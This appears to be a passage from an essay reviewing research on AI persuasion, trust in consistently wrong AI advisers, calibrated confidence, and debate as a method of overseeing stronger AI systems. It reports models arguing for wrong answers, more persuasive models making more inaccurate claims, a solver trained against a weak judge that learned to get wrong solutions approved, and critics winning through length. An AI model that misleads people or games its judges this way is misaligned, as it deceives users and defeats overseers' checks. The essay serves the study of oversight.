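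Liu and colleagues also found that Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders, hedged less, and used more extreme words such as "completely". In an exploratory analysis, extreme words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage and were the only one of five features with a clear effect. But this analysis is correlational. DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall, so confident wording is at most part of the explanation.

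Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it. They could tell Claude was wrong because they already knew the answer, and they later followed it less often (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). Quiz takers who had the same experience with a human persuader hardly changed.

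### Advisers that are always wrong

Readers who don't know the answer are in a worse position. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines what it takes for people to notice a bad adviser. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record.

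In the third experiment, 420 students talked with GPT-4.5 or saw a bare hint from it, such as "The correct answer is B". Half of them learned the right answer after each question. The fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and GPT-4.5 always backed the other answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to that answer.

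| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students never learned the answers | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, students learned the answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, students never learned the answers | 19% | 16% |

People distinguished the good adviser from the bad one when they received feedback. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, and nearly half the students gave up a correct answer to follow an adviser that had been wrong every time. The students didn't know the adviser's record, but they had been told that the adviser might not always be correct, and they were 95% sure of their own answers.

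Some students did know that the adviser had been wrong four times. If every level of reliability was equally likely beforehand, the adviser has a 1 in 6 chance of being right next time. Its disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/5, which should raise a student's confidence in the original answer from 95% to 99%. By the Bayesian standard, the 21% of these students who switched showed a bias.

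The top left figure is just as worrying for a different reason. Two thirds of students abandoned a correct answer because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. Following an adviser with a good record is sensible on average, and past accuracy is harder to fake than a confident tone. But an AI system can build a good record with little effort by answering easy questions well, then use it to mislead people on the question that matters.

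The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers recruited online. People adopted the AI's answers 83% of the time and the humans' 65% of the time, and 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed that it was one. On the last question, people accepted the AI's answer 90% of the time when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the record made little difference (51% against 45%). On the same question, people accepted the AI's true claims 1.2 times as often as its false ones (78% against 63%), and the human advisers' true claims twice as often as their false ones (65% against 33%). Being convinced by a person was therefore better evidence that a claim was true. The difference between the two ratios could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the results of Liu and colleagues' quiz.

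Jones and colleagues think that human advisers may be bad at defending falsehoods because they often don't know enough to make a false claim sound right. If so, listeners have relied on this human limitation, which used to make arguments for false claims sound worse.

Participants also failed to work out whether a bad adviser was mistaken or lying. In the first experiment, those whose adviser was always wrong rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had told the model to argue for wrong answers. The distinction matters because advice is a reason to believe the opposite only if the adviser knows the right answer and is lying.

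### Persuasion by volume of information

The case against optimized sources is weaker if they persuade people mainly by giving them information. Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so researchers measure how far people's views move and check the persuader's factual claims separately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They used another model to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

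Models were told to use one of eight strategies, and the instruction to give facts and evidence worked best. It moved people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling, moral appeals and tailoring the message to the person moved views less. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

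The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The table shows four changes that the researchers studied.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
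| Llama models train on successful past conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| A large Llama model gets instructions to invent facts | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The last row suggests that falsehoods didn't cause the persuasion. A model pushed to produce many facts seems to run out of true ones, or at least to check them less. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. That works out to about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, up from 4.7 and 0.9.

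Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of volume more directly. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the AI's advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared.

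Confident wording did not explain the advantage. The AI used fewer extreme and emphatic words than people did, although it also hedged less. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' tentative explanation. The studies used different models and topics, and the later one is much larger, so I give more weight to the volume of information as an explanation.

If people are persuaded by the information in an argument, their response may be reasonable, since 37 relevant facts are usually better evidence than 12. But this holds only if they can discount false claims and allow for the persuader's selection of facts. People in the 2026 study did neither well. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling better informed as accurate ones were. The total number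 of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Selective use of facts would be a problem even if every claim were true. A drug company that reports only the three favorable trials out of ten misleads people in this way. A person who can produce 37 facts in favor of a policy during a 14-minute chat has probably studied it. A model can find 37 facts in favor of almost any policy, good or bad, so the number of facts is almost no evidence that the policy is good (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A listener who can't weigh the individual facts may still rely on their number.

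Most of the effect also wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

### What a plain answer is worth

Most people who ask a model a question get a plain answer rather than an attempt to persuade them, and they may take the absence of hedging as a sign that the answer is reliable. How good a sign it is depends on how often the model gives guesses without marking them as uncertain.

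If a model answers every question it knows and guesses wrongly on a share $g$ of the rest, then the fact that it answers is evidence that it knows, with a likelihood ratio of $1/g$. The table applies this to three hypothetical models that each know half the answers.

| Model | Share of unknown questions on which it guesses | Likelihood ratio of a plain answer | Chance that a plain answer is right |
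|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely guesses | 5% | 20 | 95% |
| Sometimes guesses | 20% | 5 | 83% |
| Often guesses | 50% | 2 | 67% |

The same unhedged statement is strong evidence from one model and weak evidence from another. The probability that it is true also depends on how much the model knows, so a model that knows more can guess more often and still be as reliable. But a reader who learned to trust unhedged answers from a model that rarely guesses would be badly overconfident after switching to one that often does. Readers often can't tell which model wrote a text, and then they should use some average of the models' likelihood ratios.

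Developers would make a plain answer more informative by training a model to admit when it doesn't know. They can do the same for stated confidence by choosing the reward carefully. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $q$. The developers penalize it by $(1-q)^2$ if it is right and by $q^2$ if it is wrong. Its average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

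This is smallest when $q = p$, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. A reward with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

A reward can easily fail to encourage people to report their confidence accurately. Wen and colleagues paid people who judged programs $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence they paid $4 and $2, and at 50% they paid $2. Someone who was 60% sure would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and $3.20 by choosing 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing 50%, and they warned that the stated confidence wasn't a true probability. Raters who prefer sure-sounding answers give a chatbot much the same incentive.

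Training models to use calibrated language would make their confidence a valid cue again, within limits. Developers can score a model's confidence only on questions whose answers they know, and calibration may not carry over to unsettled questions. Calibration also isn't enough. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe.

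A calibrated model can still argue for a side. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the models could usually answer the questions correctly, but the instructions told them to defend the wrong option. Training a model to report its own uncertainty does little for a reader when someone else chooses the conclusion and tells the model to sound sure of it. A stated confidence level is useful when it comes from a known model that has been tested for calibration and is giving its own answer, whereas anyone can write "I'm 70% sure" in an anonymous post.

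## Whether an opposing argument makes cues safer to use

A reader who hears only one side has to guess how much to trust its polish, and a model trained to persuade can add as much polish as needed. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy called AI safety via debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. They hoped this would let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

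### How polish could cancel out

If both speakers sound equally sure, their tone supports both answers equally, so the judge doesn't need to know how valid the cue is. A judge who wrongly gives a confident tone a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies the odds by 3 for one speaker and divides them by 3 for the other, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that a speaker's polish multiplies the odds that a judge sides with the speaker by $s$, and that being right multiplies them by $v$. A lone speaker then wins the judge over at odds of $sv$ when right and $s$ when wrong. If two equally polished speakers take opposite sides, the odds that the judge picks the right one are

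$$\frac{sv}{s} = v$$

Let $v$ be 3. A judge who hears a lone, unpolished speaker ($s = 1$) accepts 75% of right claims and 50% of wrong ones. If the speaker is right half the time, the judge's verdicts are right 62.5% of the time. With a very polished speaker ($s = 20$), the judge accepts 98% of right claims and 95% of wrong ones, and accuracy falls to about 52%. In a debate, accuracy is 75% at either level of polish.

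The cancellation helps only if $v$ is above 1, meaning true claims are easier to defend than false ones. If they aren't, the judge does no better than chance. Supporters of debate argue that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, since an opponent needs to find only one flaw. But the judge also has to recognise the flaw, and Goldman's novice, listening to two experts, couldn't tell an empty rebuttal from a good one.

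The speakers must also be equally polished. If one speaker's polish is worth three times as much as the other's, the judge in the example is right 90% of the time when the more polished speaker has the true claim and 50% of the time when that speaker has the false one.

### The first results with AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. For comparison, a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, while the judge asked questions.

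| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A lone adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the speakers more persuasive, for example by having another model choose the most convincing of up to 16 drafts. This made judges less accurate when they heard a lone adviser, because advisers improved most at defending wrong answers, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because debaters improved most at defending right ones. In the debates, $v$ grew along with $s$.

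The quotation tool probably explains much of this. Khan and colleagues say that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Their judges also lacked only access to the text, whereas people supervising a very capable AI system may be unable to follow its reasoning.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a lone adviser on all nine. Whether debate also beat a judge answering alone depended on the task and the judge. It helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, but gave a small advantage or none on other tasks. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the gain was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study.

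The lone adviser is a weak baseline for judging debate because it argues for the wrong answer half the time, which few real advisers do. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the adviser choose its answer. Judges were then equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When one of two debaters chose its answer, judges caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected a few more of its right ones.

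### Whether true claims are easier to defend

Later experiments only partly support the assumption. In studies of AI advisers, Jones and colleagues found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were confident of the truth. If that holds in debates too, the true side has the smallest advantage with judges who are unsure of the answer, who most need help.

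A model may also defend true answers better only because it believes them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. When a model's belief is wrong, this advantage would make the false answer more persuasive to the judge.

Debates have nevertheless improved people's accuracy on questions outside their expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while a lone adviser lowered it by 1.3. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and went from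 51.3% to 48.8% with a lone adviser.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, and a group that starts low by bad luck tends to score higher the next time. Comparing the two groups afterwards avoids this problem, but the percentages suggest the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

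Model judges did less well. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Unlike the people, these judges mostly knew the answers beforehand, so a persuasive debater on the wrong side could talk them out of more right answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the arguments instead of summarising them. The judges who benefited ended up within three points of the critic's score. This suggests that they gained mainly by adopting the opinion of a better-informed critic, which would not help if the critic knew no more than the judge.

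Other results from the same experiments are more favorable to the assumption. Models that could solve 60% to 74% of the questions alone could correctly assess 76% to 91% of proposed answers. Checking an answer was easier than finding one, as the critic in a debate needs it to be.

### What happens when both sides train to win

The debaters in these studies mostly argued as instructed and were not trained to win the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong solutions approved, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it more in that role when the judge rejected the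 solution.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. Its accuracy also didn't decline after the peak. That matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

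But the effects of polish did not cancel out on their own. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to penalise critiques that exceeded a set limit, which worked for limits of up to 150 words but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Khan and colleagues had capped their debaters' arguments at 150 words for a similar reason. In both studies, the researchers knew that length swayed the judge and were able to measure it, but a cue that nobody has identified is harder to limit.

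### Four styles of argument in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side of a debate a stylistic advantage. They chose four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Both drew on the same facts and could not invent new ones. The models described the case, made their accusations and then rebutted each other.

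The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- *Anchoring* keeps returning to a fact from the opening as the standard for everything else.
- *Fallacy* uses a flawed form of reasoning, such as offering only two possibilities when there are more.
- *Jargon* describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms.
- *Verbosity* makes the argument longer by adding another supporting reason.

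Each story had four altered debates per style, two with the style on the correct side and two with it on the wrong side. Adding one unaltered debate per story brought the total to 68. Each of 369 participants read one debate without seeing the original story, and received a bonus if they named the real culprit.

| Who used the style | Participants | Share who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
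| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Moving the style from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's share by about 17 points. Liu and colleagues report half of that gap, 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift toward the side with the style. In the raw figures, though, first speakers did no better with a style than without one, and nearly all of the shift came from debates in which the second speaker used it. But the group that read unaltered debates was small, so the true effect may be more evenly split between the two speakers.

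The estimates for each style ranged from 7.1 points for fallacy to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, since only about 75 people saw each style. Verbosity and fallacy also change an argument's content. If a longer argument adds a second reason, that is more evidence, and a judge who gives it some weight isn't making a mistake. A fallacy is a defect in the reasoning itself. Jargon is the clearest example of a cue, and its estimate was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8. The study is therefore good evidence that how a side argues can move verdicts in a debate, but weaker evidence about cues alone.

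The researchers also screened every altered debate with six language models. They kept a version only if at least one model moved toward the side with the style and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect these styles would have in unscreened arguments. But a persuader can screen drafts in the same way, so this is a realistic test of whether a judging rule can be exploited. Arguments screened with models also swayed people, so a persuader doesn't need access to the human judge.

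The study can't show how valid these cues are in ordinary text. As with Ye and colleagues' invented citations, the researchers assigned the styles without regard to which side was right, and they didn't tell the participants this.

The most discouraging result for debate doesn't depend on the styles. Participants named the culprit about 52% of the time overall and about 51% in the unaltered debates. The truth had almost no advantage there, so $v$ was close to 1 before the researchers changed anything. The tempting innocent suspect and the short, matched speeches may explain this.

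A style sways judges more when they are undecided. In the researchers' statistical model, the styles multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.44. If the same factor applied to Khan and colleagues' human judges, who were right 88% of the time, giving one of these styles to the wrong side in every debate would lower their accuracy to about 84%.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but there were only four stories and the same side always spoke first within each, so the two in which the truthful side spoke second may just have been harder.

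Noticing the style seemed to help people resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side that argued in a biased way had agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected. Those who identified the biased side were also no better than the others at naming the culprit. We would expect this when a style has no connection with the truth, because discounting it removes an error without adding evidence.

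### Advocates of unequal skill in hard legal cases

In court, the two sides often differ in skill. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this affects the decisions of language models acting as judges. They took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 model judges (some were the same model with different reasoning settings) chose between arguments written by two different models.

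Each advocate argued for either party at random, so the merits of the cases should average out. A judge who pays no attention to the arguments should rule for each advocate about half the time. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of $n$ contests, the researchers define the judge's persuadability as

$$\frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75% of the contests, the score is 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won 63% to 91% of the time. The average scores are slightly inflated because the formula counts a lead for either advocate, so with about 100 contests per pair, even a judge who tossed a coin would score about 0.04.

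A high score doesn't necessarily show bias. The cases have no known correct answers, since experienced judges read the same law and facts and reached different conclusions, and the majority wasn't necessarily right. A better advocate may also win by raising a good point that the judge would have missed, and a judge should respond to that. But if the advocate wins by putting the same point more elegantly, the other party loses for a reason unrelated to the merits of the case.

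Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these possibilities by giving the advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them catch up. The judges' persuadability fell in 14 of 20 cases, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

In another test, each of two advocates argued against a copy of itself that lacked the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, taking 51% to 68% of the contests. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight out of eight would be very unlikely by chance, but they treat the results as independent. They may not be, because different judges could have scored the same strong or weak arguments. The summary gave more help to GPT-4o, the weakest advocate. So legal content seems to matter, but access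 to the real lawyers' points explains only a little of the gap between advocates.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, little better than chance. The model judges had rated GPT-5.1 highest and GPT-4o lowest. Both graduates also rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The model judges were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't value, but the graduates disagreed with each other so often that it is hard to say who was right.

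A judge can also score low on persuadability because it judges poorly. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the least persuadable judges, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Even the steadiest judges changed 11%. When GPT-5-nano was given only an argument against its initial view, it switched 82% of the time. It probably resisted the better advocate only because it couldn't identify the better argument.

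The comparison with one-sided arguments does show a benefit of hearing an opponent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw its own earlier verdict and then a user's argument against it, it switched 55% to 66% of the time. When it read the same kind of argument without its earlier verdict, it switched only 11% to 18% of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to chatbots' tendency to agree with users. They think a second advocate largely removes this tendency because there is no longer a single user to agree with.

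Unlike courts, developers can correct for unequal skill by running the debate twice and having the advocates swap sides. If one advocate's polish is worth $d$ times as much as the other's, the odds of a correct verdict are $vd$ in one debate and $v/d$ in the other. Multiplying them gives $v^2$, so the difference in skill cancels out. Khan and colleagues had their debaters swap sides to rate them fairly. Swapping doesn't remove an advantage that comes from the claim itself. If the false answer is simpler to explain than the true one, whoever defends it will benefit in both debates.
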